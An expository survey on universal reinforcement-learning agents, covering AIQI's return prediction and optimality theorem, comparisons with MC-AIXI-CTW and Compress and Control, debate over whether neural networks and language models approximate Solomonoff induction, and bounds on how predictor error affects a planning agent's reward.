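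| Cycle | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Action | left | right | left | left | right | ? |
| Reward | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | – |
| Return | 1 | 2 | 1 | 1 | 1 + next reward | to predict |

The return of cycle 5 is incomplete because it includes the reward of cycle 6. The agent skips it and inserts only the returns of cycles 2 and 4. Each goes between the action and the percept of its cycle (square brackets mark the returns, and the observations are left out):

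left, 0, right, [2], 1, left, 1, left, [1], 0, right, 1, …

The agent now adds "left" to the end of this sequence and predicts the next return, then does the same with "right". Suppose its predictor uses only the action and starts with a count of one half for each of the returns 0, 1 and 2. On even cycles, "right" has had one return, which was 2, so the three returns have probabilities of 0.2, 0.2 and 0.6 and an average of 1.4. "Left" has had one return, which was 1, and its average is 1.0, so the agent goes right. In cycle 7 it uses a second predictor, which works with the returns of cycles 1, 3 and 5, since the return of cycle 5 is complete by then.

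In general, AIQI has $N$ such predictors and uses them in rotation. Each is a Bayesian mixture of many candidate return-predictors, which can use the whole history. Bayes' rule updates the candidates' weights according to how well they predicted the returns. With a small probability $\tau$ the agent picks an action at random, and otherwise it takes the action with the highest predicted return.

### Improving without a plan

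The returns AIQI predicts depend on the environment and on what the agent usually does next. Self-AIXI learns these in separate mixtures and then combines them, while AIQI learns only the returns they jointly produce. AIQI improves as Self-AIXI does, from the last decision in a task back to the earlier ones.

In reinforcement learning, this procedure is called on-policy Monte Carlo control. "Monte Carlo" means that the agent learns from complete observed returns, and "on-policy" means that those returns come from its own behaviour. The agent treats its whole history as if it had followed a single policy, although its policy has kept changing.

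"Model-free" describes how the agent is built. Its candidate programs may use any computation that helps predict returns, and in a complicated environment a good candidate might well simulate the environment internally. But AIQI doesn't get predictions of the next percept from these programs, so it can't use such a simulation to evaluate a plan it has never tried.

### The optimality theorem

Kim and Lee prove that for any tolerance $\varepsilon$, AIQI has settings with which its value eventually stays within $\varepsilon$ of the best possible value. This holds with probability 1 in every environment of the class. This property is called strong asymptotic $\varepsilon$-optimality. AIQI also comes within $\varepsilon$ of the best value in the mixture of those environments, which is the value AIXI maximises by definition.

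The theorem requires demanding settings. For a tolerance of 0.1 and a discount of 1% per cycle, the agent may act randomly in at most one cycle in 10,000. It must distinguish at least 10,000 levels of return and look 917 cycles ahead, and the period $N$ must be at least 1,307. At that minimum, the agent has 1,307 predictors, and each learns from only one return every 1,307 cycles.

Kim and Lee prove this in the same way as for Self-AIXI with random exploration, except that the mixtures predict returns. Rounding and the limited horizon add small errors, and the period $N$ has to be longer than the horizon $H$. The proof considers deviations that last several cycles and applies the predictors to each of the resulting imagined histories. If $N$ equals $H$, the latest return needed by the next cycle's predictor is not yet complete. With a longer period, the returns are complete before the imagined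 deviation begins.

As with Self-AIXI, the proof gives no useful limit on how long learning takes. With the settings above, the proof has to cover deviations of up to 391 actions.

Kim and Lee extend the result to other discount schemes, provided the weights shrink at least as fast as they would if cut by some fixed percentage each cycle. This excludes Hutter's preferred scheme, in which the agent looks further ahead as it gets older, so no fixed $H$ is long enough.

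Another theorem covers interacting AIQI agents. If each agent meets the conditions, their policies converge to an approximate Nash equilibrium, in which no agent could gain more than $\varepsilon$ by changing only its own policy.

### The remaining assumption

All of these theorems assume a grain of truth, meaning that the candidates include the true distribution of returns under AIQI's own policy. AIQI has no separate model of its own actions, but it faces the same circularity as Self-AIXI because its future actions affect its returns.

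Kim and Lee use a reflective oracle, the same solution as for Self-AIXI, and say the problem has a "known resolution". *On the Computational Tractability of Robust Bandits* (2026) counts the problem as open despite the progress with reflective oracles, because it requires a hypothesis class that is both natural and general. Both descriptions are defensible, since a suitable class exists but depends on the oracle.

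### Learning from someone else's history

AIXI is also self-optimising when another policy has produced the history before AIXI takes over. If some policy can approach the best possible value from such histories in every environment of a class, AIXI can too. Kim and Lee prove that AIQI lacks this property, even if a small shortfall from the best possible value is allowed.

Kim and Lee illustrate the idea with a game of two moves, each of which is 0 or 1:

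| First move | Second move | Reward |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 0 or 1 | 0.1 |

The best plan is 0 followed by 1. Suppose that after a first move of 0, the old policy chose 1 only 5% of the time. In its records, the average reward is 0.05 after a first move of 0 and 0.1 after a first move of 1. AIQI learns these averages correctly and starts with 1, so it gets a reward of 0.1 instead of 1. AIXI learns the rules of the game from the same records, so it can work out that 0 followed by 1 is best, however rarely the old policy played it.

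More records of the same kind do not help, since they only confirm the averages. AIQI can do better once it has its own experience. If it starts with 0 by chance, it will choose 1 next, because that move led to reward in the records. Its estimate for starting with 0 then rises, though probably slowly if it has a long record of the old policy's mistakes.

Kim and Lee suggest looking at temporal-difference learning, which estimates the value of an action from the next reward plus the estimated value of what follows. One version, Q-learning, assumes that the agent will next take the action with the highest estimated value, whatever the old policy did. In this game, it would assign a value of 1 to a first move of 0, ignoring discounting. Nobody has yet proved that a universal agent of this kind is optimal. Kim and Lee also propose improving exploration, for example with Thompson sampling.

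### AIQI-CTW against MC-AIXI-CTW

Kim and Lee also built a runnable version, AIQI-CTW. It uses context tree weighting to predict returns, with one model for each of the $N$ positions in the rotation. The trees use actions, percepts and earlier returns as context, but their counts change only when a new return arrives.

Kim and Lee compared AIQI-CTW with MC-AIXI-CTW in biased rock-paper-scissors, Kuhn poker and the 4×4 grid, running every experiment with 8 random seeds. Both agents used the same tree depths (32, 42 and 96, respectively) and horizons (4, 2 and 12 cycles). In all three domains, AIQI-CTW earned more reward for the same computing time.

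AIQI-CTW is faster because it needs less computation to choose each action. In rock-paper-scissors, it distinguishes nine levels of return, one for each possible total over four rounds, so it computes 27 probabilities to choose between three actions. MC-AIXI-CTW ran 200 simulations of up to four rounds, so it had to generate up to 800 percepts to choose each action.

But MC-AIXI-CTW had much less to work with than in the original experiments. The table compares its resources with those that Veness and colleagues needed for near-optimal play:

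| Domain | Simulations per action, Kim and Lee | Simulations per action, Veness and colleagues | Learning cycles, Kim and Lee | Learning cycles, Veness and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biased rock-paper-scissors | 200 | 5,000 | 5,000 | 10,000 |
| Kuhn poker | 200 | 250 | 5,000 | 5,000,000 |
| 4×4 grid | 40 | 500 | 5,000 | 25,000 |

AIQI-CTW learned for 100,000 cycles in each domain. To keep the computing time manageable, Kim and Lee shortened the runs of MC-AIXI-CTW and reduced its number of simulations on the grid. They acknowledge that MC-AIXI-CTW can reach optimal performance with orders of magnitude more computation. Both agents ran on a Python implementation of MC-AIXI-CTW or an adaptation of it. Faster code would speed up both agents, but it would also make it practical to run MC-AIXI-CTW with the original number of simulations.

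The experiment supports the fairly narrow conclusion that when computing time is short, predicting returns works better than a shallow tree search. It does not show that AIQI-CTW would get more reward in the long run or learn more from the same amount of experience. A comparison with Active-LZ or U-Tree, which also don't search, would have been a harder test.

The optimality theorem does not cover AIQI-CTW, because Kim and Lee set $N$ equal to $H$, without the extra cycles that the proof needs, and because context trees do not provide a grain of truth. The agent also has a practical weakness, which is a mild form of the problem with another policy's records. Its actions were almost purely random at first, and roughly a tenth of all 100,000 were random, most of them early on. Context trees never discard old counts, so returns from that early behaviour still influence the estimates after the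 agent has learned to play better.

### Compress and Control

Return prediction had succeeded on a larger problem more than a decade earlier. In *Compress and Control* (2014), Veness, Bellemare and colleagues, including Hutter, used data-compression methods to estimate returns, then played Atari video games with those estimates.

Their method predicts the return indirectly. For every combination of an action and a return, it trains a separate model on the game screens in which that action led to that return. To evaluate an action, it checks which of these models fits the current screen best and applies Bayes' rule:

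$$P(z\mid s,a)=\frac{P(s\mid z,a)\,P(z\mid a)}{\sum_{z'}P(s\mid z',a)\,P(z'\mid a)},$$

where $s$ is the screen, $a$ the action and $z$ the return. Suppose that moving up has led to a return of 1 in 20% of cases and 0 in the rest. If the model for a return of 1 compresses the current screen to 4 bits fewer than the model for 0 does, it gives the screen a probability 16 times as high. The estimated probability of a return of 1 then rises from 20% to 80%.

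Unlike AIQI, this method does model observations, but only to recognise situations that preceded a given return. It never simulates the future.

The theory behind it is much more limited than AIQI's. It assumes that the environment has finitely many states, that the agent sees the complete state, and that the agent follows a fixed policy that keeps returning to every state. Under these assumptions, the estimates converge to the true values if the models of screens and returns also converge. In a test on a simplified form of blackjack with 200 states, the error shrank as the theorem predicts. But an agent that uses the estimates to choose its actions keeps changing its policy, so the theorem does not apply to the Atari experiments. Veness and colleagues called an extension to this case highly desirable and left open whether their method had any formal connection to AIXI. AIQI's theorem covers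 a changing policy and does not require the agent to see the complete state.

In Pong, each agent played for 2 million time steps and predicted its returns over 80 steps, or about five seconds of play. A game's score ranges from −21 to 21. Over the last 50 games, the agents averaged 3.29 with a model that counts how often small image patches occur, −0.09 with Lempel-Ziv compression and −17.87 with a simple pixel-by-pixel predictor. The first two agents won about half of their games. An agent using SkipCTS, a more sophisticated relative of context tree weighting, learned to play Pong almost optimally and scored competitively in two other games, Freeway and Q\*bert.

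Veness and colleagues also used SkipCTS to model the environment for a tree search. The best such agent never scored above −14 in Pong and did no better than random play in Freeway and Q\*bert, although it used orders of magnitude more computation. Small errors in each predicted screen build up when a program simulates many steps, while a return-predictor makes only one prediction per action. This comparison is stronger evidence for return prediction than AIQI-CTW's results in three small domains, because the same kind of model failed when used to simulate the environment but succeeded when used to predict returns.

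Veness and colleagues warned against drawing general conclusions from it, and later work supports their caution. MuZero mastered the Atari games by planning with a learned model that predicts rewards, values and moves instead of pixels. Compress and Control also becomes slow when there are many possible returns. Pong has few, but discounting can make the number of possible returns grow exponentially with the horizon. Veness and colleagues proposed grouping similar returns, much as AIQI now does by rounding.

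## Neural networks trained as universal predictors

AIQI-CTW and MC-AIXI-CTW predict with context trees, which compute a Bayesian mixture exactly but only over a narrow class of models. A neural network can cover a broader class, consisting of whatever sources produced its training data, but it only approximates the mixture. If those sources are all the programs a universal machine can run, with short programs more frequent, the target is Solomonoff induction, the purely predictive form of the mixture inside AIXI. Researchers have deliberately trained small networks to approximate Solomonoff induction, but they disagree about whether ordinary language models, which learn from text, approximate it too.

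### How log loss produces a mixture

A language model learns by predicting each symbol of its training data from the symbols before it. The log loss of each prediction is minus the logarithm of the probability the model gave to the symbol that came next. With base-2 logarithms, a probability of 1/2 gives a loss of 1 bit, and a probability of 1/4 gives a loss of 2 bits.

Suppose the training data come from two biased coins. For each sequence, someone picks one of the coins at random and flips it many times. Coin A lands heads 80% of the time and coin B 20%. The network sees only the flips. Among the sequences that start with heads, four in five come from coin A, so the share that continues with a second heads is $0.8\cdot0.8+0.2\cdot0.2=0.68$. The network's average loss on that second flip depends on the probability it gives to heads:

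| Predicted probability of heads | Average loss in bits |
|---|---|
| 50% (ignores the first flip) | 1.000 |
| 68% | 0.904 |
| 80% (assumes coin A) | 0.962 |

Training therefore moves the prediction towards 68%, which is also the Bayesian answer. The predictions for later flips move towards their Bayesian answers in the same way. The network can't memorise an answer for every sequence of 100 flips because there are far too many, so it has to find a calculation that gives the right answers. Here it only needs to track how many more heads than tails have come up. When there have been three more heads than tails, coin A is 64 times as likely as coin B.

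After training, the network's weights stay fixed, but its predictions still adapt to the flips in its input, which is called in-context learning. In *Algorithmic Compression via Pretrained Neural Networks*, Genewein, Grau-Moya and colleagues (2026) call such a network an amortised Bayesian predictor. The heavy computation of Bayesian updating happens during training, and each prediction then takes a single pass through the network. On this view, a prompt is evidence that can shift probability towards one of the sources in the training data but cannot add a new source.

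The exact mixture's probability for any sequence is at least a candidate's probability times that candidate's starting weight $w$. Its total log loss therefore exceeds the candidate's by at most $-\log_2 w$ bits on every sequence, at any length, as Sterkenburg proves in one line. With the two coins, not knowing which one is in use adds at most 1 bit to the total log loss.

A trained network has this guarantee only if it can represent the mixture, training finds it, and new data come from the same sources. These conditions can hold in small experiments. Genewein and colleagues review a study in which networks trained on coin flips matched the exact Bayesian predictor, and their internal states corresponded to its counts of heads and tails. In another study, the coin's bias changed at unknown moments, and the networks' total loss over 256 flips was within about a hundredth of a bit of the exact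 algorithm's.

Language models are further from the Bayesian ideal. If a Bayesian predictor gives the next flip of an unknown coin a 70% chance of heads, its forecast for the 50th flip, averaged over everything it expects to see before then, must also be 70%. Fabian Falck and colleagues found that language models that were state of the art at the time systematically broke this rule. Genewein and colleagues reply that the theory predicts Bayesian behaviour only at the optimum of training, so the violations show how far the models are from that optimum and don't refute the theory. That is fair, but it means we can't use the theory alone to determine how Bayesian any particular language model is.

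### Training on random programs

In *Learning Universal Predictors*, Grau-Moya, Genewein and colleagues (2024) generated the training data with random programs instead of coin flips. If a universal machine runs random bits as its program, a particular program of $\ell$ bits has probability $2^{-\ell}$. The outputs therefore follow Solomonoff's mixture, and a perfectly trained network would reproduce the mixture's predictions.

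Some programs never stop, so Grau-Moya and colleagues ran each one for at most 1,000 steps, with 200 memory cells and at most 256 output symbols. They used a minimal programming language with seven instructions, which move a pointer, change the number it points to, jump, or output that number. Most random programs in such a language produce nothing of interest. Grau-Moya and colleagues proved that other computable ways of sampling programs also give a universal mixture, under mild conditions such as leaving every finite program some probability. A better sampling method increased the yield of interesting programs by a factor of 137. (The theorem is weaker than it may sound. The new mixture is universal relative to a different machine, and so are the dogmatic priors of Leike and Hutter.)

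They trained five kinds of network in three sizes, each on 64 million sequences. These included Transformers, the architecture of today's language models, which can consult all earlier symbols in their input, and LSTMs, which read one symbol at a time and carry a memory forward. The other three were a plain recurrent network and two versions with an added stack or tape for storage. Each network learned one of three kinds of data:

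- On sequences from random suffix trees, CTW is the exact Bayesian predictor. The largest Transformers and LSTMs matched it, and a Transformer's predictions on a single sequence overlapped almost perfectly with CTW's. The plain recurrent networks and those with a tape did worst.
- On 15 algorithmic tasks learned together, such as arithmetic and reversing a string, the largest Transformer was clearly the best.
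- On the outputs of random programs, larger networks generally had lower losses. Sequences from longer programs were harder to predict.

The last result is the most relevant and the hardest to interpret, because nobody can compute the ideal loss. Grau-Moya and colleagues instead used an upper limit on it, based on a shortened version of the program that generated each sequence. All the networks beat this limit. But the true mixture also counts every other program with the same output, so its loss is below the limit by an unknown amount, and the result doesn't show how close the networks came to it.

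Networks trained on random programs also beat uniform guessing on the other two kinds of data. Transformers transferred best to the algorithmic tasks, though with only a small gain in accuracy, and LSTMs transferred best to the suffix trees. Uniform guessing is easy to beat, so this shows only that the program data contain some reusable patterns.

All the networks were trained on sequences of 256 symbols. On sequences of 1,024 symbols, the Transformers failed badly, even on the suffix-tree data where they had matched CTW, while the LSTMs got worse more gradually. CTW works at any length. Genewein and colleagues suspect that the Transformers failed because of how they encode positions, since positions beyond 256 never occurred in training. A network can closely match a Bayesian mixture at the lengths it was trained on without having learned a procedure that works on longer sequences.

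### Giving program outputs to language models

The reverse test measures how well a model trained on text predicts the outputs of random programs. In 2025 a computer scientist tried this in a one-week project with GPT-2, a family of language models that OpenAI released in 2019. The test used 10,000 binary outputs, written as zeros and ones separated by commas. For comparison, the computer scientist also trained one Transformer on random programs, for about a tenth as many steps as Grau-Moya and colleagues had used, and fitted several context-tree models to 10,000 other outputs.

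The specially trained Transformer had the lowest loss by a small margin. Larger GPT-2 models were not consistently better than smaller ones, although they seemed slightly better on long sequences. Every GPT-2 model easily beat the context-tree models, possibly by copying. Simple programs often print repeating patterns, and a Transformer can copy a pattern from its input even if it is longer than the contexts a tree covers. This would be real in-context learning, but it doesn't require anything like a search over programs.

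Zenil, Uthamacumaran and Ozelim (2026), in *Large Language Models are Shannon Lossy Compressors Not Solomonoff Induction Estimators*, tested 26 newer models from five families, with 0.8 to 35 billion parameters stored at 1.9 to 8.5 bits each. The models predicted streams of digits from a class of about 178,000 programs and were compared with the KT estimator, which only counts how often each digit has occurred. A mixture that gives this estimator a weight of 0.1 can never do worse than it by more than $-\log_2 0.1=3.32$ bits.

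None of the models met this limit. After 24 digits, the best model trailed the estimator by 4.5 bits, the median model by 36.5 and the worst by 128. Over 256 digits, the gaps for the three best models settled at 7 to 13 bits, while the gaps for others kept growing.

The limit of 3.32 bits is somewhat arbitrary. As Zenil and colleagues acknowledge, a mixture that gives the KT estimator a smaller weight, between about 1/128 and 1/8,000, would show a gap that settles at 7 to 13 bits. Solomonoff's mixture might not meet the limit either, since a program for the estimator takes more than three bits. The models whose gap kept growing are better evidence, because a mixture's gap can't grow forever.

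Even so, some of the loss probably has little to do with induction. Guessing evenly among ten digits gives a loss of about 80 bits over 24 digits, and the worst model's loss was higher. Zenil and colleagues found that the models put some of their probability on symbols that could not occur, and that the measure closest to Solomonoff's weighting largely tracked this misplaced probability. The GPT-2 project avoided the problem by using only the probabilities of 0 and 1 and rescaling them. Without a similar correction, the newer test partly measures how quickly a model works out that only certain digits will follow.

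### The dispute over Solomonoff induction

In *Large Language Models as Computable Approximations to Solomonoff Induction* (2025), Jun Wan and Lingrui Mei argue that minimising a language model's loss approximates Solomonoff's prior, and that next-token prediction approximates Solomonoff induction.

In the argument Zenil and colleagues describe, arithmetic coding can turn any predictor into a compressor. The compressed text takes up about as many bits as the predictor's total log loss on it. The model, the decoding software and the compressed text together form a program that prints the original, and this program contributes to the text's weight in Solomonoff's mixture. If further training lowers the loss on a text from 100 bits to 90, the program becomes 10 bits shorter and its contribution grows about a thousandfold.

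But this is only one contribution among many, and it can keep growing without approaching the total. Zenil and colleagues note that a later version of Wan and Mei's argument assumes that the programs built from the model account for most of the total. That looks implausible if the model's own size counts. DeepMind's language model Chinchilla has 70 billion parameters, and when they are included, its compressed version of a one-gigabyte text file takes up 140 gigabytes. The ordinary compression program gzip gets the same file below half a gigabyte, so a far shorter program prints the same text.

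Nathan Young and Michael Witbrock make the weaker proposal that Transformers be modeled as bounded approximations to Solomonoff induction. Genewein and colleagues argue that training data such as code, mathematics and literature come from many different processes, so a model that predicts them all well has to learn some of the algorithms behind them. They see language models as among the most practical approximations to Solomonoff induction so far. They also say that the gap is still large and will never close completely, and that no collection of human text covers the outputs of all programs.

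Zenil and colleagues object that log loss does not take program length into account. Its formula does not list programs or weight them by $2^{-\ell}$. A model with unlimited capacity reaches the lowest possible loss by reproducing the distribution of its training data, whatever that distribution is. More computation brings the model closer to this optimum but does not change it. Developers can change the optimum by filtering the data or repeating parts of it, but the change then comes from their choices rather than from the loss. In the experiments of Grau-Moya and colleagues, the weighting by program length came entirely from the generator of the training data.

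The title of Zenil and colleagues' paper is more sweeping than this argument. They accept that a Transformer could learn algorithms internally, or even a limited form of Solomonoff induction. They also restrict their verdict to purely statistical language models, and see better candidates in newer systems such as Fable and Astra, which they describe as partly symbolic. Genewein and colleagues derive the same optimum from the same formula. The two groups therefore agree on the mathematics of log loss, but disagree about how much of a preference for short programs enters through the data, the architecture and the training method, which the formula doesn't determine.

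One could also add the missing preference to the objective. *Minimum Neural Weight Norm = Kolmogorov Complexity* (2026) proves that a penalty on the size of a network's weights can supply it. As tasks become more complex, the network that minimises log loss plus this penalty compresses the data about as well as the best combination of a program and its remaining errors. The result applies only to the network that achieves the lowest possible total, which training may not find. It also requires a penalty strength that depends on the length of the best possible description, which nobody knows in advance.

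Shaw et al. (2026), in *Bridging Kolmogorov Complexity and Deep Learning*, ran into the first of these difficulties when they used an algorithmic task to test a training objective they had built to measure description length. The objective favoured a simple solution that generalised well, but standard training methods could not find it from a random start. Adding a preference for short descriptions is therefore not enough to produce such solutions, at least with current training methods.

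### Compression as evidence

Much of the evidence for the optimistic view comes from compression. Genewein and colleagues reproduce results from *Language Modeling Is Compression*, by Grégoire Deletang and colleagues, in which language models compressed types of data they had not trained on. The table shows the compressed size as a percentage of the original, excluding the size of the model.

| Compressor | Text | Images | Speech |
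|---|---|---|---|
| gzip (general-purpose) | 48.1 | 68.6 | 38.5 |
| PNG (for images) | 80.6 | 61.7 | 37.6 |
| FLAC (for audio) | 88.9 | 60.9 | 30.3 |
| Transformer, 3.2 million parameters | 17.0 | 215.8 | 228.2 |
| Llama 2, 7 billion parameters | 8.9 | 53.4 | 23.1 |
| Chinchilla, 70 billion parameters | 8.3 | 48.0 | 21.0 |

The language models, trained on text, compressed images better than PNG and speech better than FLAC. The small Transformer more than doubled the size of both, so learning to compress text is not enough to produce this ability. Heurtel-Depeiges, Ruoss and colleagues (2025), in *Compression via Pre-Trained Transformers*, found that small networks trained on several types of data compressed those types well but usually did poorly on a new type. A more general ability seems to appear between about 20 million and a billion parameters, though differences in the training data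 may also contribute.

Zenil and colleagues consider compression a weak test. Neighbouring pixels tend to be similar and sounds tend to repeat, so a model can compress images and audio without representing the process that produced them. Any good universal predictor has to compress such data, but a predictor with no model of programs can do so too. Zenil and colleagues propose comparing sequences that appear equally random under an ordinary compressor but differ in the length of the shortest program that generates them.

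For example, one sequence could consist of fair coin flips. In the other, after 20 arbitrary starting bits, each bit is 1 exactly when the bits 3 and 20 places back differ. The second sequence repeats only after 1,048,575 bits, and within that period 0 and 1 follow every context of up to 19 bits about equally often, so frequencies in short contexts don't help a predictor. But the rule is a very short program, and a predictor that favors short programs should learn it within perhaps a hundred bits. If a language model did so for many such rules that it had not seen in training, that would be good evidence of program-like induction.

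Zenil and colleagues ran a small experiment in this spirit. They wrote 11,250 rules for generating binary sequences, including rules like the one above, and picked 48 as targets. They gave each predictor the first 16 bits of a sequence and had it predict the next 64.

| Predictor | Correct bits | Rule recovered exactly |
|---|---|---|
| Equal weight on all rules that fit | 74.8% | 16.7% |
| Weight by program length | 65.4% | 10.4% |
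| Small Transformer | 54.4% | 0% |
| CTW | 53.8% | 2.1% |

CTW had a much lower log loss than the Transformer (0.81 versus 6.89) but was no better at predicting the continuation. Zenil and colleagues conclude that a predictor that compresses better does not necessarily capture the underlying rule better.

However, the experiment provides little evidence about language models. The Transformer learned from scratch on the same 16 bits, so it had no range of earlier sources from which to learn a mixture. Zenil and colleagues acknowledge this, calling it a baseline rather than a stand-in for a large language model. The top two predictors in the table received in advance a list of rules that included the correct one, and the predictor that weighted all fitting rules equally beat the one that favoured short programs. In this experiment, having the right candidates mattered more than Solomonoff's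 weighting, which Zenil and colleagues say language models lack.

Chess provides better evidence that a network can learn more than surface statistics. Genewein and colleagues describe a Transformer with 270 million parameters that learned to predict how the chess program Stockfish evaluates positions, using 10 million annotated games. Without any search, it reached a rating of 2,299 and solved 95.4% of a set of puzzles it had not seen. Stockfish reached 2,711 and 99.8% with 50 milliseconds per move. The network had evidently learned much of a computationally intensive calculation. But it learned only from Stockfish's answers, so the result doesn't show whether networks weigh competing programs by their length.

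### Starting from background information

Random programs may be the wrong standard for a model trained on a large part of the internet. *Understanding Generalization Requires Universal Induction* (Ebtekar, Hutter and Sutherland, 2026) argues that the proper ideal is Solomonoff induction with access to all the information the predictor already has, called its "information vantage point". Formally, the universal machine has a second input tape that contains this information, and every program can read it. If the text of *Hamlet* is on the tape, a program that prints the play can be very short because it doesn't have to contain the text itself.

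Data alone never determine a prediction. Suppose a function's inputs and outputs are whole numbers from 0 to 18, and we know that it maps 4 to 4, 8 to 8 and 11 to 11. We would guess that it maps 0 to 0. But the remainder of $x^3-4x^2-6x+9$ after division by 19 fits the same three points and maps 0 to 9. For each possible output at 0, exactly $19^{15}$ functions give that output and fit the data. Experience with earlier problems does not help by itself, because generalising from them also requires a prior preference among hypotheses.

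This also applies to Grau-Moya and colleagues' networks. Training on the outputs of random programs does not determine what a network does with a sequence it has never seen, so the architecture and the training method must contribute a preference. Ebtekar and colleagues cite evidence that they do. For example, a disproportionate share of a wide network's possible weight settings compute functions that a much narrower network could also compute. It is unknown whether this preference extends to short programs in general.

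The main theorem bounds how much the ideal predictor's total log loss can exceed that of any other predictor. The bound is the amount of information about the data that the other predictor's program contains and the background lacks, plus a constant. A program that contains next year's football results can achieve a lower loss than the ideal predictor, but nobody can write that program today. Adding a long string of random bits to a program makes it much longer but gives it no advantage.

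Under this standard, the objection that Chinchilla's parameters take up 140 gigabytes is much weaker, because a program that uses the parameters can be short if they are part of the background. Poor predictions of unfamiliar digit streams also matter less, since someone who has mostly read human text has good reason to expect something else.

However, the theorem guarantees only that the ideal predicts nearly as well as the language model. It doesn't bound how far the language model falls short of the ideal. The dispute is about that gap, which can't be computed with or without background information. Ebtekar and colleagues themselves describe the evidence that current systems approximate their ideal as preliminary.

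### What a small training error costs

Suppose a network does come close to the right mixture. Li and Teng (2026), in *Approximate Solomonoff Induction*, worked out how much of the mixture's guarantee survives. They measure the network's shortfall by $\eta$, its expected extra log loss in bits over a whole sequence drawn from the mixture. For a source with starting weight $w$, the network's total squared prediction error is at most about

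$$1.1\left(\log_2\frac1w+\frac{\eta}{w}\right).$$

The exact mixture could also incur roughly the first term, while the second comes from imperfect training. For a source with a weight of 1/1,000 and a shortfall of only 0.1 bits, the first term contributes about 11 and the second about 110. With a universal prior, each extra bit of program length halves the weight and so doubles the second term.

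Li and Teng show that such losses can occur. Suppose an opening has a probability of 1/1,000 in the mixture but is certain to occur with one particular source. Replacing the network's next 100 predictions after that opening with coin flips adds at most 0.1 bits to the average loss, because the opening is so rare. A developer would hardly notice this in the average. But if the source is deterministic and binary, the network now always makes 100 useless predictions on it.

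Averaged over all sources by weight, the extra error is only of order $\eta$. Li and Teng suggest this helps explain why language models can do very well on broad benchmarks and still fail on unusual tasks. It may also explain why a model that predicts text well can do badly on the digits of a random program. Rare situations matter more for an agent than their frequency in the training data suggests, because the agent's own actions can lead it into them.

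If developers make an important but rare kind of data ten times as common in training and keep the overall shortfall the same, the bound's second term for that data shrinks by a factor of ten. Li and Teng see this as a justification for fine-tuning and for adding synthetic data, including the random-program outputs that Grau-Moya and colleagues used.

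## What a good predictor guarantees about the agent that uses it

Suppose an agent chooses once per episode between two actions, each of which gives a reward of 1 or 0. The safe action gives 1 with probability 0.5. The risky action gives 1 with probability 0.4, but the agent's model predicts 0.6. The risky action appears in only 1% of the training episodes, so this error adds only about 0.001 bits per episode to the model's log loss. But the agent plans with the model and takes the risky action every time, so the error now affects every episode. The agent receives an average reward of 0.4 per episode instead of 0.5.

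Unlike a passive predictor, an agent influences which situations it meets, and planning leads it to the branches that its model overrates. Underrating a branch can also reduce the agent's reward. If the risky action succeeded 90% of the time, but the model predicted 10% and nobody had tried the action in training, the agent would never take it. Its predictions about the actions it did take would be perfect, but it would average 0.4 less reward per episode than if it took the risky action.

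In *Approximate Universal Prediction under Interaction*, Suwandi (2026) uses examples like these and works out how much of a predictor's accuracy carries over to an agent that plans with it.

### The transfer bound

In Suwandi's setting, a network learns to predict percepts from episodes with a fixed number of cycles. Each training episode takes place in an environment picked at random according to the prior weights, and a "behaviour policy" chooses the actions. As in passive prediction, minimising log loss moves the network towards the Bayesian mixture. Afterwards an agent with a different policy uses the network. The bound depends on three quantities:

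- The training error $\eta$ is the network's expected log loss over a training episode, minus that of the exact mixture, in bits.
- The prior weight $w$ of the true environment is its share of the training episodes.
- The coverage ratio $\kappa$ measures how far the agent's behaviour departs from the training data. For every history and next action, divide the probability of getting there under the agent's policy by the probability under the behaviour policy, with the environment drawn from the mixture in both cases. The largest of these ratios is $\kappa$. If the agent always takes an action that the behaviour policy took in one episode out of ten, $\kappa$ is 10.

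In the true environment, the network's total squared prediction error over an episode is then at most

$$2\ln 2\left(\log_2\frac1w+\frac{\kappa\,\eta}{w}\right).$$

For an environment with $w=1/1024$, the bound on total squared prediction error is about 14 if there is no training error. A training error of 0.01 bits raises it to 28 if the agent behaves as in the training data ($\kappa=1$), and to 156 if $\kappa=10$. A sharper version of the bound gives about 7, 28 and 122 for the same three cases. The squared error of a single prediction can't exceed 2, so a bound of 156 is useless for episodes shorter than 78 cycles.

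With $\kappa=1$, this is Li and Teng's bound for passive prediction, apart from a constant factor. As in their result, the bound is smaller on average. The extra error averaged over all environments by weight is at most $\kappa\eta\ln 2$, or 0.07 for $\kappa=10$. This average bound doesn't depend on the weight $w$, but it still grows with $\kappa$, so the guarantee is weaker for an agent that acts differently from its training data, even if it only meets typical environments.

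Making a kind of environment more common in training raises $w$ but does not lower $\kappa$. $\kappa$ falls only if the training data include other sequences of actions. If a share $\gamma$ of the training episodes follow the agent's policy from start to finish, $\kappa$ is at most $1/\gamma$.

### When the two kinds of rarity multiply

The product $\kappa/w$ is a worst case. Suwandi shows that the factor for any one prediction is the coverage ratio at that point, multiplied by the factor by which the history so far has raised the weight of the true environment. At the start, the second factor is 1. Once the history is enough to identify the environment, its weight has risen from 1/1024 to 1, so the second factor is 1,024.

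If all environments behave identically until the last cycle, no history identifies the true environment before the network makes its last prediction. The factor $1/w$ then disappears, and the sharper bound for $\kappa=10$ falls from 122 to about 8.

The rarity of an action and the rarity of an environment can both count in full even when the rare action comes first. Suppose the agent begins with an action that the behaviour policy took in 10% of episodes, the next percept reveals the environment, and the network then makes another prediction. In training, the history before that prediction had a probability of $\tfrac1{10}\cdot\tfrac1{1024}$, about one in 10,000, but for this agent in this environment it is certain.

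Suwandi also proves that no general bound can improve on this one by more than a constant factor. In a universal mixture, infinitely many computable environments allow an extra error of order $\kappa\eta/w$. The construction adds a rare action to the rare opening that Li and Teng used. If the behaviour policy took that action 10% of the time, the network can make ten times as many useless predictions for the same training error.

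Requiring the predictor to be computable does not help, since a computable predictor can make the same errors. But the theorem shows only that a network with low training error *could* fail this way. It does not establish whether ordinary training produces such networks.

### From prediction error to lost reward

A prediction error costs the agent nothing unless it changes an action. Suwandi's planning bound therefore measures lost reward, with the total reward of an episode scaled to lie between 0 and 1. It compares the agent with one that plans using the exact mixture. If the agent plans perfectly with its network, and both its policy and the ideal one have a coverage ratio of at most $\kappa$, it loses at most

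$$\sqrt{2\ln 2\;\kappa\,\eta}.$$

For $\eta=0.01$, the bound is 0.12 with $\kappa=1$ and 0.37 with $\kappa=10$. The weight $w$ does not appear because the loss is an average over the mixture. Because the bound scales with the square root of the training error, cutting it to a tenth requires a hundredfold reduction in that error. The square root is unavoidable when two actions are nearly tied, as in the opening example. If the agent chooses from a finite set of policies and the best one leads by more than the bound, the agent picks it.

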